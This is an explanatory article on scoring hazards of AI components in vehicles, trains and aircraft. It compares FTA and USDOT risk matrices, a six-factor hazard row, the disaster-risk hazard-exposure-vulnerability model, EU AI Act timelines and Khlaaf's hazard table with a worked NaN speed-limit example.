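# Risk tables for AI in safety-critical transport: scoring hazard rate, magnitude, vulnerability and exposure

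## What a risk table for an AI hazard contains

Risk assessment in transport means listing the ways a vehicle, track or control system could hurt someone, judging how much each one matters, and deciding which to deal with first. Engineers assessed brakes, signals and flight controls this way long before any vehicle used machine learning, and they usually record the results in a table. Each row holds one hazard, a condition or event that can lead to harm. Each column holds one factor that makes the hazard more or less serious, and the assessor scores the hazard on that factor, often only as low, medium or high.

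An automated vehicle's camera system might fail to report a pedestrian on a city street. The shortest record of this hazard has two scores, one for its probability and one for the severity of the result. The two scores place the hazard in one cell of a grid that safety engineers call a risk matrix. A longer record has six entries: the hazard's source, the asset it threatens, its rate, its magnitude, and the asset's vulnerability and exposure. Many of the short record's problems arise because it combines facts that the longer record lists separately.

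### One cell in a matrix

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) published a plain account of the two-factor method in September 2024, in a whitepaper that one of its scientists wrote with two researchers at NASA. Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, define harm as realised damage or injury to people or property, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm. A fault is narrower: a hazardous event in which some element of the system operates in an undesired way. Severity measures the harm from a realised hazard. Probability is the likelihood of an event on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a rate is the expected number of events over a given time and can exceed 1. Risk is then probability times severity:

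R = P × S

The product is an expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that missed pedestrians lead to one collision in 10 million kilometres and that one such collision in ten is fatal. The expected harm is one death per 100 million kilometres. A brake defect that kills once in 50 million kilometres is twice as bad, and the two together cost three deaths per 100 million kilometres, a figure to hold against a safety target for the whole vehicle. Yu and colleagues want assessors to do both things, rank single hazards to see which to tackle first and total them to see whether the system meets its requirements. (The example uses a rate where the formula has a probability. For rare events this hardly matters: at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one event in time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.)

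Assessors seldom have such numbers, but they can use a matrix without them. The whitepaper's matrix is a sketch, with low, moderate and high on each axis. The Federal Transit Administration's *Sample Safety Risk Assessment Matrices for Rail Transit Agencies* (2019), which is voluntary guidance, has classes that assessors could apply. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible) and likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable), so a cell has a name such as 1E. Each cell has a risk level. High means the agency must act, medium means executive management must decide, and low means the risk is acceptable after a review.

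Both sides of this grid are ordinal scales, whose classes are ranked but whose steps have no fixed size. In the FTA sample, a "probable" event happens at most twice a year, an "occasional" one at most once a year and a "remote" one at most once in five years, so the first step down halves the maximum rate and the second divides it by five. On the severity side, nobody could say how many hospital stays are equivalent to a death. The classes support little more than comparisons such as "B is more likely than C". Multiplying or adding the class numbers treats ranks as amounts and leads to errors.

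Suppose an agency thinks it unlikely that its vehicle will ever kill a pedestrian this way in its service life, which is likelihood E. The guide has two sets of sample criteria for severity. Under the first, a death is "critical", class 2, and cell 2E is low. Under the second, more detailed set, the death of one pedestrian in the right-of-way is "catastrophic", class 1, and cell 1E is medium. The choice of criteria therefore determines whether the hazard gets a routine review or goes to the executives.

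The guide's worked example is also inconsistent. It scores three possible consequences of a puddle on a workshop floor: a minor slip (4C), a broken limb (3C) and a fatal blow to the head. It describes the fatal blow as catastrophic but labels it 2E, "critical", and rates it medium, although the guide's matrix rates 2E as low. FTA also offers a version of the grid with only numbers and letters because people read the class names differently, which seems sensible given the inconsistency in this example.

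The puddle example also raises the question of what P in the formula measures. The guide has assessors score the likelihood of each consequence, so one hazard can sit in three cells. Yu and colleagues describe probability as how likely the hazard is to arise. For a missed pedestrian, these two probabilities could differ by orders of magnitude. Most misses harm nobody, since the person is on the pavement or the camera detects them a fraction of a second later. An assessor who pairs the frequency of misses with the severity of a death will overstate the risk badly, and readers can't detect the error from the cell label alone.

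### One row with six columns

The assessor records each of these separately in a six-column row. The entries below are invented, and a real table would also define the threshold between low and medium.

| Source | Asset | Hazard rate | Magnitude | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few training images of pedestrians at night | Pedestrian crossing the road | Medium: 1 miss per 10,000 pedestrians encountered | Medium: impact at 30 km/h | High: nothing protects the body | High: 20 pedestrians encountered per operating hour |

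The source is whatever gives rise to the hazard. A dirty lens or an overheated processor could also make the camera system miss someone, and each should have its own row because their rates and remedies differ. A source need not be a fault. In functional safety, the discipline that deals with malfunctions, carmakers label a component QM (quality management) if it falls outside the discipline's safety levels. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that a QM component can still contribute to a hazard while working as designed. An assessor who looks only for malfunctions will leave such sources out.

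The asset is the person, property, service or environment that the hazard can harm. Here it is the pedestrian, but a passenger thrown forward when the vehicle brakes too late is a second asset and needs a second row. In cybersecurity, an asset is something of value that an attacker could compromise, and the two meanings get mixed up when one team does both safety and security analysis. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, run both analyses on the camera perception of a self-driving car. Their security tables list sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs as assets. In a safety table, the network's outputs belong under source.

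The hazard rate is how often the hazard occurs. It is meaningless without a unit, which is usually per operating hour, per kilometre or per demand (each occasion on which the system has to work). *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) uses a per-demand rate, giving its simulated vehicle a fixed chance of overlooking a hazard each time it enters a hazardous situation. Accidents were visibly more probable when that chance was 1 in 1,000 than when it was 1 in 10,000.

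Under the FTA's illustrative thresholds, the rating of a detector's misses can depend heavily on the unit used. An event is "frequent" if it happens more than once in 500 operating hours or in more than 15 per cent of the instances of a process, and "probable" if it happens in 10 to 15 per cent of instances. A detector that missed 9 per cent of pedestrians would rate below "probable" per instance. If it encountered 20 pedestrians an hour, however, it would miss almost two every hour, which is hundreds of times the hourly threshold for "frequent".

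Magnitude is the strength of the hazardous event itself, regardless of its effect on the asset. For a collision, impact speed is the natural measure. Vulnerability is how likely or how badly an event of that strength harms the asset. A 30 km/h impact does little harm to someone belted into a car but can kill a pedestrian. Tables with a single severity column merge the two and lose information, as a simple scoring rule in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that assist with automotive hazard analysis, shows. The rule gives the top severity class to any event that involves a pedestrian or cyclist. For other road users, the class depends on the difference in speed: 30 km/h or more is the top class, 15 to 30 the next, anything below that the third, and no difference the lowest. A car that nudges a pedestrian at walking pace therefore scores the same as one that hits them at 60 km/h.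 This caution is defensible, but it means that slowing the vehicle down doesn't lower the severity score for pedestrians and cyclists, the people whom lower speed helps most.

USDOT's *National Roadway Safety Strategy* (2026) already treats "human mistakes and human vulnerability" as two separate things to design for. It describes an approach that keeps the risk of a mistake low and also makes sure that, when a mistake does lead to a crash, the impact on the human body does not kill or seriously injure anyone.

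Exposure is how often, for how long or in what number assets come within reach of the hazard. Assessors took this column and the vulnerability column from the study of natural disasters. Exposure is easy to count twice. In the row above, 20 encounters an hour at 1 miss per 10,000 encounters make 0.002 misses an hour, or one in 500 hours. On a road with two pedestrians an hour, the figure drops to one in 5,000 hours, although the detector is no better. If the assessor enters that hourly rate as low and then enters exposure as low too, the low number of pedestrians is counted twice. A rate per demand avoids this because, unlike a rate per hour, it does not include exposure.

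Even a six-column table has no obvious place for the chance of avoiding a collision after the AI fails. If the AI misses a pedestrian, a radar may still detect them, a safety driver may brake, or the pedestrian may jump back. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, scores part of this chance as controllability. In a six-column table, the assessor has to decide whether "hazard" means the miss or the resulting collision, and record that choice.

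### Mitigation as movement on the matrix

Before any scoring, Yu and colleagues sort AI components by the part they play in the vehicle. In a supporting role, the AI does something unrelated to the journey, such as recommending items on the infotainment screen. In a functional role, it helps with the journey but not with safety, for instance by predicting traffic for the navigation system. In a safety-critical role, such as obstacle detection or lane recognition, an error directly affects people and property. The first two roles still carry some risk, because an infotainment system can impair the driver's performance and a bad route can leave a vehicle stranded somewhere unsafe. The assessor uses a component's role to decide how much scrutiny it needs, but Yu and colleagues add that identifying the role does not show that the component is safe.

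They then show mitigation as movement across the matrix. A simpler environment makes the AI's task easier, which lowers the probability of failure. Giving the AI a smaller role lowers the severity of its failures. Doing both moves the hazard diagonally towards the low-risk corner. They rank three environments by complexity: an automated people mover on a protected guideway is low, a highway is moderate, and a city street is high.

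Restricting the environment means narrowing the operational design domain, the conditions of place, speed, weather and traffic in which an automated system is meant to work. Yu and colleagues give three examples: cars that drive only on highways, trains that keep to their own right of way, and aircraft that fly only to airports and on routes for which the developer has training data. A risk matrix shows all three as the same arrow towards lower probability, whereas a six-column row shows which components each one changes. The aircraft restriction addresses the source of the hazard and lowers the hazard rate. The train's right of way mostly reduces exposure, since fewer people are on the track. Keeping cars to highways also reduces exposure, but it raises magnitude because the cars go faster, and it may raise the hazard rate per encounter if the training images contain few people walking on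 highways. The highway restriction may still be worthwhile on balance, but the matrix's single arrow omits the higher magnitude and the possible rise in hazard rate.

The severity arrow has a similar problem, because the direction in which a safeguard moves the hazard depends on whether the row describes a failure of the detector or of the vehicle. The whitepaper treats a redundant monitoring system, or an operator who can take over, as making AI failures less severe. This is right for the detector, since a miss that a second sensor catches hurts nobody. For the pedestrian, the safeguard changes frequency, since a collision at 30 km/h does the same damage as before but happens less often. The whitepaper makes the same pairing inside the component, where better performance lowers probability and redundancy lowers severity. It also warns that several models voting on each image offer little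 protection if poor training makes them all fail on the same one, a hazard that deserves its own row in most tables.

USDOT has not replaced this account. Its page of publications on highly automated systems lists the 2024 paper as the second in its series on AI assurance, and lists no third. In September 2026, *Learn & Connect*, a page from the department's office for intelligent transportation systems (ITS JPO), listed "AI Assurance & Risk Management" among its topics in development. The department's new AI policy, from August, covers only its own staff's use of AI. The most likely source of change is the national strategy for automated vehicles of 3 September 2026. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the strategy is not a rulemaking and binds nobody, but that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, is preparing a first notice towards minimum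 performance standards for automated driving. Such standards could give assessors firmer values for the rate column.

### Learned components and how they fail

The source in the example row, too few images of pedestrians at night, belongs to a learned component, a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. It could not appear in a table for a conventional braking system, which has no such component. To build a pedestrian detector, engineers collect images in which people have marked every pedestrian. They then run a program that adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the detector's output agrees with the marks, so no line of the finished code describes what a pedestrian looks like.

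Hardware fails because material wears or a part gives out at random, so engineers can run many copies, count the failures and calculate a rate. Conventional software does not wear, but a coding error is there from the first day and produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur, until somebody corrects it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes how hardware safety relies on measured random failures, while software developers apply increasingly rigorous techniques to reach a required safety integrity level. That level stands for a probability of failure on demand, but nobody has measured that probability for software, so developers rely on careful development instead. People often call the failure rates of conventional software "impossible to quantify" because the failures come from design errors rather than physical mechanisms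 or variability, an attitude Yu and colleagues trace to DO-178, the aviation software standard.

A missed pedestrian fits neither pattern, because nothing has worn out and no programmer wrote a wrong line. The detector has settings that work on most images and fail on some, and nobody can list the failures in advance. Pavlitska and colleagues divide the causes into nature and nurture. Nurture covers biased data, poor labelling and too little training, which better data can often repair. Limits built into the technique count as nature and are harder to remove. For example, a tiny, deliberate change to an image can flip the output. The closest entry in their own safety table is a failure to detect objects in unseen conditions, which they attribute to a lack of generalisation and score for severity, exposure and controllability. The division is useful in the source column because "too few night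 images" suggests a repair, while an inherent limit may leave only the option of restricting where the vehicle drives.

A learned component is easier to score than ordinary software in one respect, because its performance is statistical. Engineers can show a detector 100,000 marked pedestrians and calculate the proportion it misses, much as they would test relays on a bench. For this reason, Yu and colleagues doubt that "impossible to quantify" carries over from ordinary software to machine learning. But they still see a difficulty, because they expect many hazards to come from inputs that nobody considered in training.

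A hypothetical example shows how much unfamiliar conditions can raise the hazard rate. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 on its test images. In service, 98 per cent of encounters resemble those images. The other 2 per cent do not (low sun on a wet road, a person carrying a mattress), and the detector misses 1 in 5 of them. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 0.005. That is 1 in 200, five times the test figure, and four-fifths of the misses come from the unfamiliar 2 per cent. Only the 1 in 1,000 is measured. The 2 per cent and the 1 in 5 are guesses, which more test images of the same kind would not improve, so the rate column should show which figures are measured and which are guessed.

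A narrow operational design domain helps here because it keeps many unusual inputs away from the detector. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) discusses both the probabilistic behaviour of learned components and the need to ensure safety within a defined domain. But developers change the domain over time. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how a small, low-speed deployment in one area can grow over a vehicle's life into something with entirely different capabilities. When the agency exempts such vehicles from federal standards, it now issues operating terms that it can revise as the system changes, instead of a single fixed set. A risk table needs to be revised in the same way. When the developer adds night driving or a faster road, the old scores for rate, magnitude and exposure no longer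 apply, even if the camera is the same.

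## The hazard, exposure and vulnerability model taken from disaster risk

Authorities often cannot reduce a natural hazard. They cannot make a volcano erupt less often, for example, so to save lives they have to keep people off its slopes or help those who live there survive. Disaster researchers therefore assess exposure and vulnerability separately from the hazard, and since 2022 several groups have applied the same split to AI.

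### Three factors for one volcano

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, define the factors using the example of a volcano. The hazard is the source of potential harm, here the eruption and its lava flows, and its frequency, intensity and duration all matter. Exposure covers the people, buildings and infrastructure that the eruption would affect. (In ISO 26262, exposure instead means how often a driving situation occurs.) Vulnerability is how susceptible those people and buildings are to harm, which depends on such things as shelters, emergency supplies and workable evacuation plans. Risk requires all three factors, so an eruption on an empty island poses no risk.

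The six-column row is a more detailed version of this model. It splits what disaster researchers call hazard into three columns (source, rate and magnitude) and what they call exposure into two, one naming the assets and the other counting them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a volcano erupts once in 200 years and two villages lie below it. In the first, 10,000 people live in the path of the lava, and good roads let all but 2 per cent escape. In the second, 400 people live in the path, but the one bridge out is so narrow that half of them die. An eruption would kill 200 people in each village. Probability and severity are identical, so both villages fall in the same cell of a risk matrix, yet they need different measures. A second bridge that cut the death rate to 2 per cent would save 192 people in the second village. The first village already has good roads, so its main remaining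 option is to let fewer people live in the path.

The split leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged. Its use is to show which part of that number somebody could change.

Climate researchers use the same three factors. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) traces them through the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research for governments. It also adopts a fourth factor, response, which Simpson and colleagues added in 2021 and which covers the measures already in place against the risk. An evacuation plan could count as a response, whereas Zanotti and colleagues put it under vulnerability. Either choice works as long as the assessor doesn't count the same plan twice.

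### The transfer to AI

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Zanotti and colleagues accept that definition but think it gives too little help to anyone deciding where to intervene. With technology, unlike with volcanoes, people can often change the hazard, the exposure and the vulnerability. Several countries removed a hazard by banning asbestos. Closing a bridge that shows signs of structural failure reduces exposure, and antivirus software makes computer users less vulnerable.

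Three AI examples illustrate the three factors. A skin-cancer detector is risky mainly because of the hazard, since a wrong diagnosis can kill. A system that recommends videos or adverts does little harm to any one user but reaches almost everyone on a platform, so its risk comes from exposure. Social robots in elder care or teaching usually make harmless mistakes in front of a few people, but those people are elderly or children, so the concern is their vulnerability. An assessor who scored only the severity of harm to a single user would rank the recommender near the bottom and miss the risk created by its reach.

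The examples are clear because a single factor dominates each one, and Zanotti and colleagues assign the levels by judgement, without a scale. Their advice on new systems is more useful to a transport operator. When nobody can predict the hazards, they suggest limiting the number of users at first, which reduces exposure while the developer collects data. They concede that a small trial may not reveal problems that appear only at scale. Low exposure also means the operator learns the hazard rate slowly. The pedestrian row in the previous section had 0.002 misses an hour. At that rate, one vehicle would produce about two misses in a 1,000-hour trial, too few to estimate the rate reliably, while a hundred vehicles running 1,000 hours each would produce about 200.

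Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, put the model into a formula. Their subject is the risk of permanent catastrophe from advanced AI, but they begin with general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Here "hazard" covers both how severe a hazard is and how prevalent it is. They call the equation notional and say that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Putting class numbers into the equation would repeat the error of multiplying ranks. The interaction means that the value of a safety measure depends on the other factors. A seatbelt, for instance, saves more lives among people who often drive on dangerous roads than among people who rarely drive.

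In their example of a car crash, driving more slowly reduces the hazard, choosing less dangerous roads reduces exposure, and wearing a seatbelt reduces vulnerability. A single score for crash risk would hide that these are three separate decisions. But the example works only for someone inside the car. The driver's seatbelt doesn't make a pedestrian less vulnerable, so each row of a risk table needs to name the asset at risk before anyone scores vulnerability.

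Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a longer version that divides the product by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. They argue that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero and the risk limitless. But the formula would also make even a trivial hazard infinitely risky wherever nobody could recover from it, so the division, like the multiplication, should not be taken literally.

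Novelli and colleagues come closest to a working method. They object that the AI Act sorts systems into four categories (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk) mostly by field of use, so a system gets the same category however and wherever people use it. They would instead assess scenarios and break each factor down into drivers, the individual conditions that raise or lower it. Drivers can add up or compound, or one can trigger another.

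One worked example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Poor training data is one hazard driver and opacity is another. Together they can produce a system that consistently overestimates the danger from certain groups without anyone noticing. If the system were transparent, people could find and correct the flaw in the data. The exposed assets are the defendants and legal principles such as equality. Sources of vulnerability include ethnicity and poverty, which reinforce each other, and the limited data literacy of judges and lawyers. One response is a rule that keeps postcodes out of the model. The probability of a wrong prediction alone would not show any of these factors, or that making the model transparent could lower the risk even if the data stayed the same.

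The method then puts these factors back into a matrix, where hazard and response drivers set the likelihood, and hazard sources, exposed assets and vulnerability set the severity. The likelihood axis has five equal bands from 0 to 1 but no unit, so the assessor's choice of unit can change the rating, as it did with the FTA's thresholds. For example, a detector's errors might kill someone once in 10 million encounters with pedestrians. Per encounter, that likelihood is in the lowest band, where the matrix rates even harm of the top severity class as limited risk. But a fleet with 10 million encounters a year has a 63 per cent chance of at least one death in that year, so if the assessor measures likelihood per year, the matrix rates the same detector as unacceptable.

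Novelli and colleagues add a second stage to check whether the category is proportionate. They score how far the category's restrictions impair the value the system serves, here public safety, and weigh this against the importance of a competing principle, here that punishment requires guilt. In the reoffending case the result is (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4, the upper limit of the 1 to 4 range they consider proportionate. The 16 is their number for the "unacceptable" category. Had they chosen 32, the categories would rank the same, but the result would be 8 and the category would have to change. They say that the numbers are for clarity and that rankings could replace them. Two of the team later moved further from arithmetic in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), which proposes qualitative legal reasoning about deployment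 scenarios.

### Whose vulnerability?

In the volcano example, vulnerability is a property of the villagers. When the model is applied to AI, the term can also describe the AI system or the institutions around it. Hendrycks and Mazeika first apply it to a driver without a seatbelt, but two pages later they write that research on robustness, an AI system's ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations, "reduces vulnerability". Novelli and colleagues also count a lack of supervisory bodies as a vulnerability.

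Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, define vulnerabilities as internal weaknesses of the AI system and hazards as sources of harm external to it. They compared 16 frameworks for assessing AI risk from governments, companies and other organisations. None specified which risk factors it covered, so Xia and colleagues worked this out from each framework's questions. By their count, all 16 deal with vulnerability and 15 with hazard and exposure. Because they define vulnerability as a weakness of the AI system, their count doesn't show how many frameworks cover how easily people get hurt.

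A tram example, with invented scores, shows why the definition matters. Suppose low evening sun can blind the camera that triggers a tram's emergency brake, so that the tram hits a person on a crossing at 15 km/h. One line runs past an office park, and its trams have only a camera. Another runs past a care home, and its trams also have radar, which low sun doesn't affect.

| Reading of "vulnerability" | Office park, camera only | Care home, camera and radar | Remedy the column points to |
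|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness of the AI system | High | Low | Add radar; train on more low-sun images |
| Fragility of the people hit | Medium | High | Fit a softer front and a guard that keeps a fallen person off the wheels |

An operator with money for one line would start at the office park if vulnerability means the camera's weakness in low sun, and at the care home if it means people's frailty. Both weaknesses are real, but in a six-column row the first would be counted twice, because it is already entered as the source and already raises the hazard rate. Entering it again as vulnerability also leaves no place to record that a frail person may die in a collision that a younger one survives.

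The simplest rule is to assign vulnerability to whatever is listed in the asset column. In a safety table, this is usually a person, but in a security table it may be the detection software itself, in which case a weakness in the software is properly called a vulnerability.

The draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management*, uses both meanings of vulnerability. It lists "vulnerabilities", alongside cyber threats, as possible causes of a hazard. It also defines a "vulnerable group" as people who face more risk because of their socio-economic circumstances or a protected characteristic, and it includes everyone under 18. Membership of such a group can't be used to score vulnerability in a collision either. A 17-year-old seated inside the tram belongs to a vulnerable group and a healthy 40-year-old on the crossing may not, but the tram is far more likely to kill the 40-year-old.

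### What European law asks for in late 2026

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a risk management process in which they identify and estimate risks, take measures against them, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The Act doesn't specify how to calculate a risk. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) found no specific method in the Act's impact assessment or the Commission's later guidelines, and showed that the word "combination" in the Act's definition of risk allows at least three readings.

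The first approach measures risk as expected harm, R = P × S. The second also weighs the benefits of the system and the costs of regulating it. In the third, the assessor looks at severity first and estimates probabilities only for hazards above a threshold. The choice of approach can change which hazard ranks higher. A train collision that kills 200 people once in a million years causes an expected 0.0002 deaths a year, and a door fault that kills one person a century causes 0.01. The door fault's expected harm is fifty times greater, but a severity-first assessor would start with the collision. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act is closer to the severity-first approach, because it bans some uses of AI regardless of the probability of harm.

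Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk. One way is to collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. A shuttle operator with a few hundred accident-free hours could do this without saying anything false. They recommend that providers give estimates under several interpretations, which would at least make the choice visible.

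The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC put the draft standard prEN 18228 out for comment in May 2026 and plan to publish it on 30 March 2027. It would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it specifies no acceptable levels. It keeps the two-part definition of risk and includes exposure, along with the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm, in probability. A provider could therefore fill in a six-column table and then condense it into the standard's two factors, but nobody could recover exposure from a finished probability score. The draft's concept of an asset is also narrower than the one in a typical transport table, because damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure counts as harm only if it can injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights.

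The duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them and, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set fixed dates in place of one that depended on the readiness of standards. A table by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which Annex III of the Act lists by use, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026.

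The Act's full duties apply directly only to products in Section A of Annex I. Cars, trains and aircraft are in Section B. For them, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under each sector's law, and manufacturers then follow those rules. FEDIL's table puts aviation and automotive components under the August 2028 date, which could mislead a carmaker into expecting the full duties on that day.

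| AI system | How the high-risk duties arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the management of road traffic | Directly, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Pedestrian detection in a car | Through vehicle approval law | When the Commission adopts rules |
| Obstacle detection on a train | Through rail interoperability law | When the Commission adopts rules |
| Safety component in an aircraft | Through the Aviation Safety Regulation | When the Commission adopts rules |
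| Person detection on a forklift | Through the Machinery Regulation | Commission must act by August 2028 |

The forklift is in the last row because the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply to machinery, and that a manufacturer should in principle avoid a second conformity assessment. Trade unionists see a gap in protection. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. In their example, no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, so an assessor could enter the accident in the rate column but would have to leave the source column blank.

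## A hazard table that records source and asset

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* offers a hazard table with columns for source and asset, and a method for filling it in. Heidy Khlaaf wrote it for Trail of Bits, a security company, in March 2023, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. The table is for all kinds of AI systems, but one of its three sample rows concerns a self-driving vehicle.

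### Twelve fields and a runaway vehicle

Each row has an ID and twelve fields. In the vehicle row, an invalid number ends up as the speed limit in the planning module, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed.

| Field | What the assessor enters | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard source | What gives rise to the hazard | System implementation |
| Hazard description | The hazardous condition | A "not a number" value reaches the speed limit |
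| Trigger event | What sets it off | A calculation with too little numerical precision |
| Application | The field of use | Automotive and transportation |
| Users | The role of the people involved | Model user |
| Vector | The part of the system through which the hazard arises | Model: source code |
| Protected characteristics | Any trait, such as race or age, that matters to the hazard | Not applicable |
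| Assets | What the organisation could lose | AI system components |
| Potential effects | The harm that may follow | Uncontrolled acceleration, with a risk of injury or death |
| Hazard risk index | A code for severity and frequency | No entry |
| Recommended mitigations | Actions that would lower the index | No entry |
| Index after mitigation | The new code | No entry |

The last three fields are empty because Khlaaf left scores and mitigations out of the sample rows for reasons of layout.

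A computer stores NaN ("not a number") when a calculation has no valid result. For example, rounding might turn a value that should be exactly zero into a tiny negative one, and the program then takes its square root. The program can keep running, and any sum that includes a NaN gives another NaN, so the value spreads. If the vehicle's computed speed becomes NaN, a check for whether it is greater than the limit always returns false, however fast the vehicle is going.

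This has happened on a real machine. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, by Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, describes five years of feeding invalid values to 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries. In one robot, the current speed rather than the limit became NaN, and the robot sped up indefinitely. A line or two of code that rejects a NaN before any comparison would have prevented this. Hutchison and colleagues judged that checks on single values could have prevented 58 of the bugs they found, checks that values agree with each other could have prevented 40, and only 14 could not have been prevented by either.

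### Reading the hazard risk index

The hazard risk index is a code such as 2B that combines a severity class with a frequency letter, like the cell names in the FTA's matrix. Class 1, catastrophic, includes death, permanent total disability and "direct harm". Class 2, critical, includes discrimination or manipulation that may lead to mental or physical harm, and serious errors that affect many people. Class 3, major, covers injuries or serious errors that affect a few people, and class 4, minor, covers those with no long-term harm. Each class also has its own level of environmental damage and asset loss.

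These classes fit vehicles badly because they were first written for language models. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the first version for Codex, an OpenAI model that writes program code. A passenger who loses a leg in a crash fits both class 1, as direct harm, and class 3, as one injured person. The 2022 version listed permanent partial disability under class 2, and a transport operator would benefit from restoring that line.

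The 2023 grid gives only the codes. For the decision that goes with each code, the assessor has to return to the scheme that Khlaaf and colleagues published in 2022:

| Severity | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| 2 Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
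| 3 Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
| 4 Minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the operator must stop and fix the problem immediately, and "undesirable" means that upper management must accept or reject the risk. A runaway vehicle can kill, so it belongs in class 1. The likelihood letter then determines whether the operator must stop (C) or can carry on after a review (E). But Khlaaf sets no thresholds for the letters and leaves the estimation of likelihood outside the paper's scope, so two competent assessors could reach opposite decisions about the same NaN.

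The assessor rescores the row after each round of mitigation until no undesirable risk remains. In a sample row from 2022 about people who use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems, controls such as a request limit change the index from 1E to 3E. The listed effect is still death, so it is hard to see why the severity should fall. The decision doesn't change, since both codes are acceptable after review. In the vehicle row, a check for NaN lowers the frequency and leaves the severity at 1. If the check works by stopping the vehicle, the assessor also needs a new row for a vehicle that stops in traffic.

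Even a perfect check would leave the row at 1E, because the scale has no level below E. Khlaaf recommends building such frameworks on the US military standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which has a sixth level for hazards that the designers have eliminated.

### Who repairs the fault, and whose harm counts

Because the vehicle row lists "system implementation" as its source, it goes to the programmers of the planning module, who can add the check. If the invalid number (NaN) had come from a broken wheel sensor and the assessor had entered "sensor" instead, the supplier would have replaced the sensor, but the speed comparison would still not catch a NaN from anywhere else.

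*AI Hazard Management* (2023) gives the developer the main responsibility for hazards in the AI system. If a hazard affects the whole application, a wider group has to deal with it, including experts in the field of use. The Department of Defense standard goes further and requires one field for the cause and another for the person and organisation who must act. Khlaaf's table has no field for a responsible person, so the source entry has to identify both the cause and who should act, and it is often too vague to do so. Khlaaf says the 2022 list of sources, with entries such as "application" and "regulatory and legal oversight", is too general for finding hazards systematically, but still uses it as a first breakdown.

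A bigger problem is that the asset field has no option for passengers or pedestrians. Khlaaf took the asset category from cybersecurity, and its options are computing power, data, tools, AI system components, human resources, money and physical assets. In the vehicle row, the asset is the AI's own components, and people appear only in the free text under effects.

An assessor who scored the harm to the listed asset would put the fault in class 4, since restarting the software costs almost nothing. A passenger's death is class 1. At frequency C, the fault would be acceptable without review if scored as class 4, but grounds for stopping operations if scored as class 1. A transport version of the table should list the people at risk as assets.

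### Where the list of hazards ends

No assessor can list everything that might go wrong with an AI system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls the task intractable because harm can arise in so many ways, and it fixes only the upper levels of its hazard catalogue. Khlaaf limits the list by borrowing the operational design domain from self-driving vehicles. The assessor chooses one application and one level of detail, such as the whole product or a single module. Khlaaf compares this choice with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. The assessor then goes through the options for users, vector, protected characteristics and assets and looks for hazards in their combinations, even where none seems likely.

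Even with the application fixed, eight roles, seven kinds of asset and nineteen protected characteristics (or none) give 8 × 7 × 20 = 1,120 combinations, before the assessor considers any vectors. Most of these combinations will be empty for a NaN, but age and disability matter for a pedestrian detector, because a small child or a wheelchair user looks different in camera images.

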